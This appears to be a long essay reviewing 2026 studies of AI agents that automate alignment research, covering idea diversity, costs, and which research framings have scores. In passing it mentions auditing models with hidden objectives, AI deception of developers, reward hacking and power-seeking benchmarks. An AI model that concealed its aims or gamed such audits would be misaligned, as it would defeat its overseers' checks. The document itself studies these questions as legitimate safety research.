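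Another trial was closer to how an AI company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received initial training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could create training data but not invent new training methods, a limit meant to keep the search cheap. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65% on the Petri alignment score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

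That is a striking result for two and a half days' work, and better evidence than April's production trial that agents can help with commercial models. But the agent optimised for the same type of audit used for the comparison, while Anthropic's full training has to make a model safe and useful in many situations that the audit doesn't cover. The authors also didn't test whether the agents' improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that developers often carry out.

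### Research questions without a score

Both Anthropic experiments gave agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. It used two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent the central question of each. The findings weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look them up. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

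One question, which bears on safety, was whether researchers can break down a language model's "persona", or stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits that they can measure and control by altering the model's internal numbers. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing. The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the writing and the conclusions. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unreliability from the model's internal workings and, when these failed, concluded that no such method could work.

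The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. The graders also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents failed in what they did next. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring problems:

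1. **Judging what would count as good research.** The agents rejected promising hypotheses after small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as important findings.
2. **Responding creatively to criticism.** AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims.
3. **Abandoning a failing approach.** The agent working on tabular data discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never fundamentally changed direction again.
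4. **Using time and money sensibly.** The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
5. **Following instructions over several days.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, for example.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software. Nearly all the same problems appeared, but this agent overspent early and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

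Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that their doubts could have influenced the design. The team also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in advanced AI research. The study is therefore weak evidence about what the best agents can do now. It is stronger evidence that success on scored tasks doesn't imply success on open questions, since the same model, Opus 4.8, beat the human ideas in August.

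Later models can propose useful small experiments cheaply. *rTaste* (October 2026) evaluated the early research judgement of agents, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For every $100, single agents produced 13 small experiments rated sound, valuable and new, or about $8 each. This fits the finding that agents' opening hypotheses are good. We can't tell from the result whether newer agents can keep a project going through weeks of disappointing results.

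### What an hour of research costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. This apparent 37-fold saving counts only inference, the charge for running the agent's model, and leaves out the GPUs that train and test every method. The April figure of $22 included both inference and GPUs, so the $4 August figure doesn't show that agents became five times cheaper in four months.

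*Athanor* (2026) describes a system for agents that run their own training experiments. One of its campaigns used about 416 agent-hours and cost about $11,800. Inference accounted for 9% of the cost, and GPU time, priced at $3.49 an hour, made up the rest. The agents spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs to finish.

| Work | What the price includes | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, Chen and colleagues | Pay | $150 |
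| Agents, Chen and colleagues | Inference only | about $4 |
| Agents, *Athanor* | Inference only | about $2.60 |
| Agents, Wen and colleagues | Inference and computing | about $22 |
| Agents, *Athanor* | Inference and computing | about $28 |

Human researchers need GPUs too, so a fair comparison includes computing costs for both. The saving then depends on how much computing each experiment needs. In the August runs on larger models, each agent had eight GPUs, which would cost about $28 an hour at the *Athanor* price, seven times as much as the agent's inference. With the same equipment, a person would cost about $178 an hour and an agent about $32, so the saving shrinks from 37-fold to less than sixfold. These ratios compare only prices, and an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

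Supervision adds another cost. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks designing and testing neural networks. It needed one to two hours of human oversight a day during active periods, plus occasional interventions. If it was active five days a week, that oversight would cost between $7,500 and $15,000 at $150 an hour. Its roughly 2,400 GPU-hours would cost about $8,400 at the *Athanor* price. Oversight could therefore cost more than computing, and the study does not claim that using the agent is cheaper than employing a researcher.

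For small experiments with a fixed score, though, automation saves a lot of money. The ten main August searches used at most 2,400 agent-hours. At $4 an hour, that is about $6 of inference for each of the 1,601 methods. Half an hour of training adds less than $2 at the *Athanor* price, and testing adds somewhat more. A human researcher who used the full eight hours to write up one untested idea would have cost $1,200.

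It has become cheap to try another method against a score that people have already chosen. Chen and colleagues still had to choose the ten failures, find benchmarks for them and inspect about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work, designing evaluations, to replace proposing and running experiments as the main bottleneck in alignment research. In terms of the earlier model, the cost of execution has fallen sharply for these tasks, but people still have to decide how to score a new framing, if it can be scored at all.

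## Do parallel AI researchers explore different ideas or the same ones?

Agents can now try another method for a few dollars, but extra attempts broaden a search only if they differ. Agents that run on the same model, read the same papers and watch the same leaderboard could easily keep proposing the same methods. In both of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, the researchers measured how often this happened.

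### Measuring variety in bits

Their measure, idea entropy, shows how evenly a group of researchers spreads over different kinds of method. Sort the group's ideas into kinds, let pᵢ be the share of ideas that belong to kind i, and calculate

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose eight agents face a problem with eight kinds of method. If each agent tries a different kind, each kind's share of the agents is 1/8 and the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If all eight try the same kind, the entropy is 0. If seven try one kind and the eighth tries another, it is about 0.54 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of kinds, which is eight in the first case, one in the second and about 1.5 in the third.

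In both experiments, Claude sorted the agents' ideas into categories, and the measured variety depends on those categories. Two agents in the same category may have quite different ideas, and two versions of one idea count as variety if Claude puts them in different categories.

### Loose directions in April

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team had its own loose starting direction, while those on the second had none. Claude sorted both teams' ideas into eleven kinds, such as filtering the training data, combining several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few kinds, especially self-training. The directed team's ideas stayed varied, and it improved faster and finished with a higher score.

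The directed agents worked out their own concrete ideas as they went. During development, the researchers had tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents then did much worse. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and more sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work. Agents that had committed to one of these kept using computing power on it, when they would otherwise have moved on after an early failure.

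This comparison involved only one full team in each setting, so luck may explain part of the difference. The directions may also have helped by pointing agents to promising areas, not only by keeping them from exploring the same ideas. Wen and colleagues still suggest that variety might replace research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are promising. If taste only means choosing directions that turn out to score well, a team that can try many directions may not need much of it.

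### One training approach per failure in August

The agents in the August experiment searched more narrowly. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper by J. Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. All the agents working on a failure had the same survey of that literature, so they started with the same information about what works.

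The agents could still change methods during a run. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they switched from imitating example answers to preference optimisation once it performed better, around the middle of the run. On privacy violations, hallucination and reward hacking, they kept trying different kinds of method until the end.

AI researchers that converge on one kind of method can lose a lot if a better kind exists, as a further test on sycophancy shows. Chen and colleagues restricted one team to training the model to imitate example answers, but let it choose the data almost freely. Its best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score, although the team proposed more methods than any other in the comparison. A second team, which could also train the model to match a copy of itself acting as a teacher, reached 18.7%, and an unrestricted team reached 26.4%. In this test, trying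 many methods of one kind did not make up for being unable to use a better kind, though each figure comes from a single run.

It is less clear whether variety itself improved the results. Chen and colleagues report no correlation between breadth and performance. Averaged over the ten runs, entropy stayed near half its maximum and drifted down slightly, while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence, because a best-so-far score cannot fall, regardless of variety.

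They also point out that the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, while the search was still diverse. Chance alone could produce that pattern. If the scores of 150 methods were drawn at random from a bell curve centred on no improvement, the best of the first 37 would average about 80% of the best of all 150.

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by giving agents ideas from the human researchers. For jailbreaks, they set up 21 teams of five agents. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea shared by all five agents, and seven got five different ideas, one per agent. The teams with five ideas started out more diverse than those with a shared idea, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three groups were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, or effectively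 1.3 kinds of method. The teams without a human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. This fits the study's larger comparison, in which starting from a human idea made no difference.

Agents had to implement the human idea faithfully first, but they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. They also shared a forum and a leaderboard. The test therefore created extra variety only briefly, so it can't show what lasting variety would have achieved.

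### Forcing agents to be original

In two more searches, Chen and colleagues pushed agents away from obvious ideas. A judge model with web access rated how surprising each proposed method would be to someone who knew the literature, and rejected any that scored 60 or less out of 100. With this filter, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Even without it, the agents' winning methods were about as original as the human ideas, which scored 36 and 41.

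The filter almost guaranteed higher novelty scores, since it excluded everything below its threshold. It is more interesting that agents could find surprising methods that worked. On the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, the novel method beat the ordinary winner for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking. In the behavioural audits, the novel power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary winner, but the novel sycophancy method was less safe than the ordinary winner and only slightly better than no training. Two cases are too few to tell whether originality helps on average.

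This kind of filter also checks each method separately. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. Every proposal from a team could therefore pass a novelty filter even if the team's idea entropy is low.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The agents in the April and August studies received different kinds of direction, which may explain why the April results seem to show that people should direct agents and the August results that they don't need to.

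| Experiment | Starting point | Variety | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, one team | No direction | Fell quickly | Lower |
| April, one team | A different loose direction for each agent | Lasted | Higher |
| April, development runs | Specific ideas written by Claude | Skewed towards a few kinds | Much worse |
| August, seven teams | No human idea | Near 0.4 bits in the second half | Highest, within the margin of error |
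| August, seven teams | One specific human idea for the whole team | 1.5 bits, then near 0.4 | No better |
| August, seven teams | A specific human idea for each agent | 1.9 bits, then near 0.4 | No better |

Giving agents specific ideas did not help in either study. Giving them loose directions helped in April, but nobody tried this in August. Loose directions may guide agents for longer because an agent whose first idea fails can try another in the same area, whereas an agent assigned a single idea has no reason to stay near it once it fails. The August problems also had established solutions in the literature, which may have made agents more likely to converge. Settling the question would require repeating the August searches with a different loose direction for each agent.

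Research on other machine-learning tasks gives some support to the April result. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analysed 11,000 attempts at tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Agents whose first few ideas included more varied model designs, as measured by entropy, tended to win more medals (a correlation of 0.57). Stronger underlying models produced more varied ideas and were also more successful, which could explain much of the correlation. But performance fell when the researchers told the agents to propose similar ideas, so at least some of the effect came from variety.

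Among agent programs using the same model, those that explored more widely tended to do better on *FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine-learning research tasks. When one program was run with different models, however, variety mattered less than the models' other abilities. Sustained variety probably helps a search, but it can't make up for a researcher's lack of ability.

### How alike are language models' ideas?

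Agents may converge on the same ideas partly because language models tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that answers were very similar, both when one model answered repeatedly and when different models answered. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

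In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found this evidence weaker than it looked. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river, but the rest included many different comparisons. The original study also counted two answers as converging if their numerical representations were similar enough. By that standard, 20–32% of pairs with different ideas would count as converging because both answered the same question. Pairs in the original study still passed the threshold two to three times as often, which suggests some real similarity. Rewording the prompt made the answers less similar on the numerical measures, but it didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

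Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models with people's answers in 13 languages, and the models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. A research team could therefore gain some variety by mixing models instead of running extra copies of one.

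Research proposals show a similar but smaller gap. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields. For each idea, they provided five published papers as a starting point and asked for novelty. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same research areas, and this pattern held in every field except mathematics. The AI ideas were also closer to the starting papers than later human work was. Even ideas from different language models were closer together than the human papers.

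The gap was largest, at about 11%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the study, which OpenAI has since replaced. The other four models were small, so these results don't suggest that better models would do better. Some of the gap may come from style, since an agent writes every proposal to the same template while human papers have many different authors. That would be the same kind of measurement problem that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the metaphors.

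### When AI narrows science, and when it broadens it

AI tools could narrow research even if people still choose the questions. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, measured by how far the papers lay from the centre of their sample. Papers that built on the same AI work were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data.

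These figures compare AI papers with other papers, so they don't prove that science as a whole became narrower. If the AI papers were in addition to research people would have done anyway, total coverage could have grown. Most of the AI in the sample also predated language models, and the study left out computer science and mathematics. Still, the pull towards data-rich problems has a parallel in alignment, where agents can work most easily on failures that already have benchmarks.

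AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, by contrast led scientists to study more of the neglected proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Before AlphaFold, a scientist who chose a neglected protein had to work without structural information or pay to obtain it. AlphaFold removed much of that disadvantage. Automation could broaden alignment research in the same way if it reduced the resources needed to explore neglected framings more than those needed for popular ones.

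### What people still contribute to ideas

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) found that people still made a large difference on a more open-ended task, although the August results suggest that agents no longer need people's ideas for methods. The researchers asked an agent to create benchmarks for testing other research agents. The agent had to decide what was worth measuring, find source material, write the tasks and design the grading. A good benchmark had to be difficult without being broken, so the researchers looked for low scores from the AI systems that attempted it and used a judge model to reject faulty versions.

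Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Meta's Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100, which left little room to measure improvement. When a person told the agent in one sentence to test whether AI could judge authors' replies to peer reviewers, Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the resulting benchmark. Its score fell to 43.5 when the agent had a detailed specification and a chosen set of sources. Claude Opus 5, which played no part in building the benchmarks, scored 98, 83 and 66 on the same three benchmarks. On a second topic, detailed direction again produced a harder benchmark than one sentence did, but Opus 5's scores differed by only about six points.

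The unaided result comes from one run, in which the agent also chose its own topic. The detailed instructions came with curated sources, so we can't tell which helped more. But the contrast with the April study makes sense. Wen and colleagues had already defined success, so their directions only had to steer the agents toward different ideas. The agent in the October study had to define success itself, and a one-sentence direction gave it little help with that.

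A study of product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), also suggests that people add variety when they choose the problem. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas. Ideas scored 0.739 for diversity when a person chose the problem and AI proposed the solution, but only 0.575 when an agent repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder. Telling a model to be bolder can therefore make its ideas more alike.

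### Different methods, same framing

In each of the two Anthropic experiments, people chose the framing before the agents started, and the agents' approaches differed only in method. The April experiment was framed as scalable oversight, and an agent could not have earned points by questioning whether a small model was a good stand-in for human supervisors. The August experiment was framed as iterative alignment, and only better results on behavioural tests counted.

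Entropy over methods can't show this limit, but we can also measure entropy over framings. If each method belongs to one framing, total entropy is the entropy over framings plus the average entropy over methods within each framing. Eight agents with eight different methods always have 3 bits in total. If they share one framing, 0 bits come from framings and 3 from methods within that framing. If they divide evenly among four framings, 2 bits come from framings and 1 from methods within them. Only the team with four framings has any protection against a mistaken framing. Each Anthropic team had 0 bits of entropy over framings, however varied its methods were.

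No known experiment has compared rival framings of alignment developed by AI agents, though one may exist. The closest is *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), which trained a small language model to propose more original research. The researchers sorted its proposals into seven broad research paradigms. Training raised coverage of these paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943 out of a maximum of 1, equivalent to about 1.4 extra paradigms. Models can therefore learn to propose a wider range of research. However, the paradigms were general types of scientific work, and proposing an unusual project is much easier than developing a new account of what alignment requires.

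For now, people who want agents to explore several framings would have to assign those framings. Results from the jailbreak teams suggest that different starting points won't keep agents exploring different ideas if they then share a forum and compete on one score. Separate teams with separate leaderboards might explore different ideas for longer, but isolation can weaken results. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents working on sycophancy from sharing results, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% with sharing, in one run of each kind. Each team would also need its own way to measure progress, which some framings don't yet have.

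## Which approaches does automation make cheap, and which stay expensive?

Agents work best when they can tell whether each attempt made progress. Only some framings of alignment come with a way to measure progress, so automation is unlikely to save the same amount of work on each.

### Three ways of checking research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score has improved. An example from alignment is reducing how often a model flatters its users. Both of Anthropic's 2026 experiments also belong in this group.

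Carlsmith calls the next group normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the result and what would test that interpretation. For example, researchers trained language models on insecure computer code and found that the models became misaligned much more broadly. They couldn't use a score to determine how important this was or what caused it, but they could test each explanation with another experiment. Carlsmith also includes mathematics in this group, because people are good at checking proofs.

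Conceptual research has to rely on thinking and argument, because neither experiments nor proofs can settle its questions before people have to act on the answers. Examples in alignment include theories of agency, accounts of how a future AI might deceive its developers, and overall arguments that a system is safe to release. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such work, since disagreements in philosophy and futurism last much longer than those in the empirical sciences.

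Which of these groups research belongs to depends on what checks are available, not how much insight it takes. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Research can also move between groups. Deceptive AI was once a purely theoretical subject, but researchers can now test some of the theory on real models.

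Work gets harder to check from one group to the next because fewer things can expose a mistake. When a task has a score, the agent learns how well it did after every attempt. In normal science it gets data that someone has to interpret, though later experiments often reveal a bad interpretation. A mistaken concept may never produce a surprising result that would expose it. Automation is harder when mistakes are hard to detect, because developers lack a reliable signal for training the agent and struggle to judge what it produces.

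The boundary between the last two groups is unclear. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also relies heavily on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different figures. Presumably someone has to work out what each figure measured before using it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weak at this kind of judgement.

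Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why alignment has an unusually large share of such work. Developers can measure an AI's capabilities directly, but they can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They have to study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough. Agents may therefore make it cheap to run many approaches well before they can be trusted to choose which ones to run.

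### Designing the measure

In November 2026, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divided the field by what the work is for:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments, given some notion of what alignment researchers are aiming for.
- **Conceptual research** improves that notion, including how to measure it.
- **Direct work** makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

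Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. The agent that improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in August was mostly doing direct work.

The most important choice in this scheme is to classify benchmark design as conceptual research. The people who run experiments now usually design the measures too, and Cotton-Barratt says this is often the hardest part. But AI could plausibly automate the rest of empirical research and leave benchmark design to people. The low price of agents in August therefore excludes the conceptual work of designing the benchmarks, which people had already done. A researcher who worried more about undeserved praise than about agreement with false beliefs would have needed different sycophancy benchmarks from those of Chen and colleagues, and the agents might then have found different methods.

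Cotton-Barratt also expects automated empirical research to arrive without special effort, because it needs many of the same abilities as research on making AI more capable, which companies are already automating. Conceptual research lacks the clear signals of progress that empirical research has, so automating it would take deliberate work, such as collecting training data and building benchmarks. If that is right, the gap between framings that are easy to explore and those that are hard will grow unless somebody acts to reduce it.

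### Which framings have a score

Iterative alignment gives agents the most scores to improve, since its supporters define progress as improvement in measured behaviour. But agents can't do all of this work cheaply. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, so agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each trial would take far longer than the half hour of training that the August methods needed.

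Researchers can score some parts of scalable oversight. Chen and colleagues list it among the hard-to-supervise problems, while Wen and colleagues gave agents a score for one version of it. These positions are compatible because the score is valid only if a small model can stand in for human supervisors. Debate has a similar limit, because researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know.

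In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, people have found a way to score work that previously had no score. Interpretability supports several framings, since anyone who distrusts behavioural tests has reason to look inside the model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Agents had to search 131,072 features for the one that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text. They wrote test sentences, saw which features responded and submitted the best match.

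The score averaged three measures: how prominently the feature responded to the concept, how well it distinguished the concept from similar material, and how much more the model wrote about the concept when the feature was strengthened. Features chosen by experts scored 85.6 overall, and those chosen by the best of ten agents scored 65.8. The best agents nearly matched the experts at distinguishing concepts (92.9 against 98.9) but did much worse at changing what the model wrote (31.5 against 57.8). They also often misread their own measurements.

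Tan and colleagues could build this benchmark because people had already found good features to compare against. They also told the agents which concept to look for. An interpretability researcher investigating a dangerous model may not know which concept matters, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can work that out.

Agent foundations is harder to score. AI can help with its proofs, and AI systems have become much better at mathematics since February. That month, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But the organisers of First Proof said that most modern research consists of working out what the question is, a point Anthropic (2026) repeated in a research roundup. In agent foundations, that means finding a definition of agency worth proving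 theorems about.

*The Counterexample Game* (2026) suggests that repetition alone won't produce a useful definition. In its experiment, language models repeatedly looked for counterexamples to a definition and repaired it. After many rounds, the definitions kept returning to the same sub-concepts and became longer and less natural. AI models could generate thousands of definitions of agency this way, but people would still have to decide whether any was useful.

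### When every framing gets cheaper but the field narrows

Suppose a field has a budget of 24 units and can work within two framings, only one of which has a score. An attempt in either framing costs 8 units, so the field can afford three attempts in total. AI then lowers the cost of an attempt to 1 unit in the scored framing and 6 units in the unscored one. The same budget now buys 24 attempts in the scored framing or four in the unscored one. Making an attempt in the unscored framing used to mean giving up one attempt in the scored framing, and now it means giving up six.

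Whether the field should narrow depends on how soon further attempts stop helping. Suppose exactly one of the two framings is right, with equal odds. An attempt within the right framing succeeds with probability s, and an attempt within the wrong one always fails. If the field makes a attempts in the scored framing and b in the unscored one, its chance of at least one success is

½[1 − (1 − s)ᵃ] + ½[1 − (1 − s)ᵇ]

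| Chance that an attempt in the right framing succeeds | Best split before AI | Best split after AI | Chance of success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 in one framing, 1 in the other | 24 scored, 0 unscored | 3%, 19% |
| 10% | 2 in one framing, 1 in the other | 18 scored, 1 unscored | 14.5%, 47.5% |
| 30% | 2 in one framing, 1 in the other | 6 scored, 3 unscored | 40.5%, 77% |

At the new prices, the field should abandon the unscored framing if attempts rarely succeed, even though that framing has become cheaper. The field is then better off than it was at the old prices, but its chance of success can't exceed 50%, however cheap scored attempts become. If attempts often succeed, six are enough to learn most of what the scored framing can offer, and the field should spend three-quarters of its budget on the unscored framing.

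Most of the gain in the August searches came early in each run, which favours spreading effort across many approaches. But the model's planner knows what success is, while a research team sees only its score. That score can keep rising even when the team has misunderstood the problem, so the team gets no signal to stop. Anyone who wants work on the unscored framing to continue may have to set money aside for it in advance.

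The real difference in cost may be more than sixfold. Agents can try another scored method for a few dollars, but no known experiment has shown a similar saving in developing a new definition of agency.

Some people in the field think it already heavily favours work with measurable results. The 2026 post *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The only exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center, probably a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One commenter called the claim a significant overstatement and counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work, but agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability. The commenter added that incremental work looks more exciting as AI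 improves, because current problems come to resemble the long-run ones. That is a legitimate reason to do more incremental work, and cheap agents would be another.

### Where the freed time goes

Wen and colleagues gave the most direct reply in April, saying that agents free people for vaguer work that needs more judgement. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, similarly expects people to spend the freed time building threat models, designing new metrics and interpreting surprising results.

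This is plausible. Arb Research counted 500 or more people working on iterative alignment. If agents freed a tenth of their time and all of it went to other framings, those framings would gain the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers, a large increase for the small groups that *PSA* listed.

Designing evaluations would take some of that time. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) gives a rare estimate of how much. One test bed that Marks worked on, a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find, took 8 to 12 person-months, and Marks guessed that another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3. At that rate, fifty more would take 6 to 12.5 person-years, at most 2.5% of what 500 people can do in a year. Evaluation design therefore needn't use up all the freed time, although few people may be able to do it well.

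It is less certain that researchers would spend the rest of the freed time on other framings. Someone good at training models may have no interest in or talent for decision theory. Most of these researchers also work for companies, which benefit quickly from better-behaved products and may ask for more of the same research. Nobody seems to have checked whether researchers who use such agents have moved to vaguer problems.

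### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith offers a different reply, which is that cheap experiments can improve the tools people use to check conceptual work. With many automated empirical researchers, the field could test those tools on a much larger scale. Carlsmith suggests several experiments:

- Have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see which form of debate leads an uninformed judge to the truth.
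- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people who missed them at first.
- Train an AI on problems that people can check easily and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones that they can still check.

This would help every framing that depends on argument, including those with no score of their own. But each experiment needs cases where someone already knows the answer or can recognise good work, and these are scarcest in conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a strong objection, even when they disagree about the large questions. Experiments on narrow questions could therefore yield tools for finding flaws in a theory of agency. The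 tools would be least tested on large questions, such as whether the field needs a theory of agency at all.

Carlsmith is also unsure how much such tools can do. A crowd of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if AIs broke it into small pieces and debated each one. But conceptual work may be easier to automate than it looks. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy, and the models can revise an argument without waiting for an experiment.

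Even if the plan works, work on conceptual framings has to wait until the tools are ready. Carlsmith accepts this order, partly because he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. Someone who thinks the field has misunderstood the problem would not want to postpone the work that might reveal the mistake.

### Giving more framings a score

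Benchmarks could let agents work on more framings, and researchers have begun to build them for conceptual work. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of written positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Human experts rated each critique on qualities including how central its target was to the position, how strongly it attacked that target and how correct its claims were. More capable models were better at rating the critiques, but reasoning at length first didn't usually help. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combined three benchmarks to measure reasoning that has no practical empirical test.

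The research group Epoch AI publishes scores on one of these benchmarks, which measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments correlate with the average ratings of human experts. The experts disagree enough that the benchmark's creators estimate a maximum correlation of about 0.85. A model near that maximum could help sort a large number of arguments. But it would have learned to agree with the average expert, who may undervalue an unfamiliar framing. Recognising a good critique of an existing position is also a very different task from proposing a better position.

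*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* makes a broader proposal. frmsaul wants one large, popular benchmark for safety research, so that AI companies compete on it as they do on programming. Suitable tasks include making models resist jailbreaks and finding hidden problems in models. frmsaul says other questions are harder to score, such as whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models. If a popular benchmark left those questions out, it could widen the gap between approaches, because companies would train their agents to do the research that is already easiest to automate. The benchmark would support a wider range of approaches if it reported separate results for each framing and left visible gaps where nobody had a good measure.

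Adopting a new score can also change what researchers are trying to learn. Marks proposes that alignment auditors, who look for hidden faults in models, should aim to build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate on standard test beds. One example is model diffing, where researchers currently try to find out how two models differ. Under the proposal, they would instead try to build a tool that helps an agent find a planted fault. Progress would be easier to measure, but a discovery about how models differ would get no credit unless it helped the agent find the fault.

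Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that great science often replaces the terms in which people compare theories. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the biological problems that Darwin's theory would solve. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment, and thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads them. Marks agreed about bad metrics but defended this one because it came from long thought about auditing. Marks also argued that solving a problem no one else can solve is good evidence of real insight, and gave the physicists who built the atomic bomb as an example.

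Marks has the better argument about auditing. Auditors aim to find hidden faults, so a score for finding them closely matches their goal, provided the test beds are realistic. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, doubted they would be. Current models are bad at concealing their aims, so ordinary behavioural tests catch them more easily than they would catch the systems that most worry Greenblatt.

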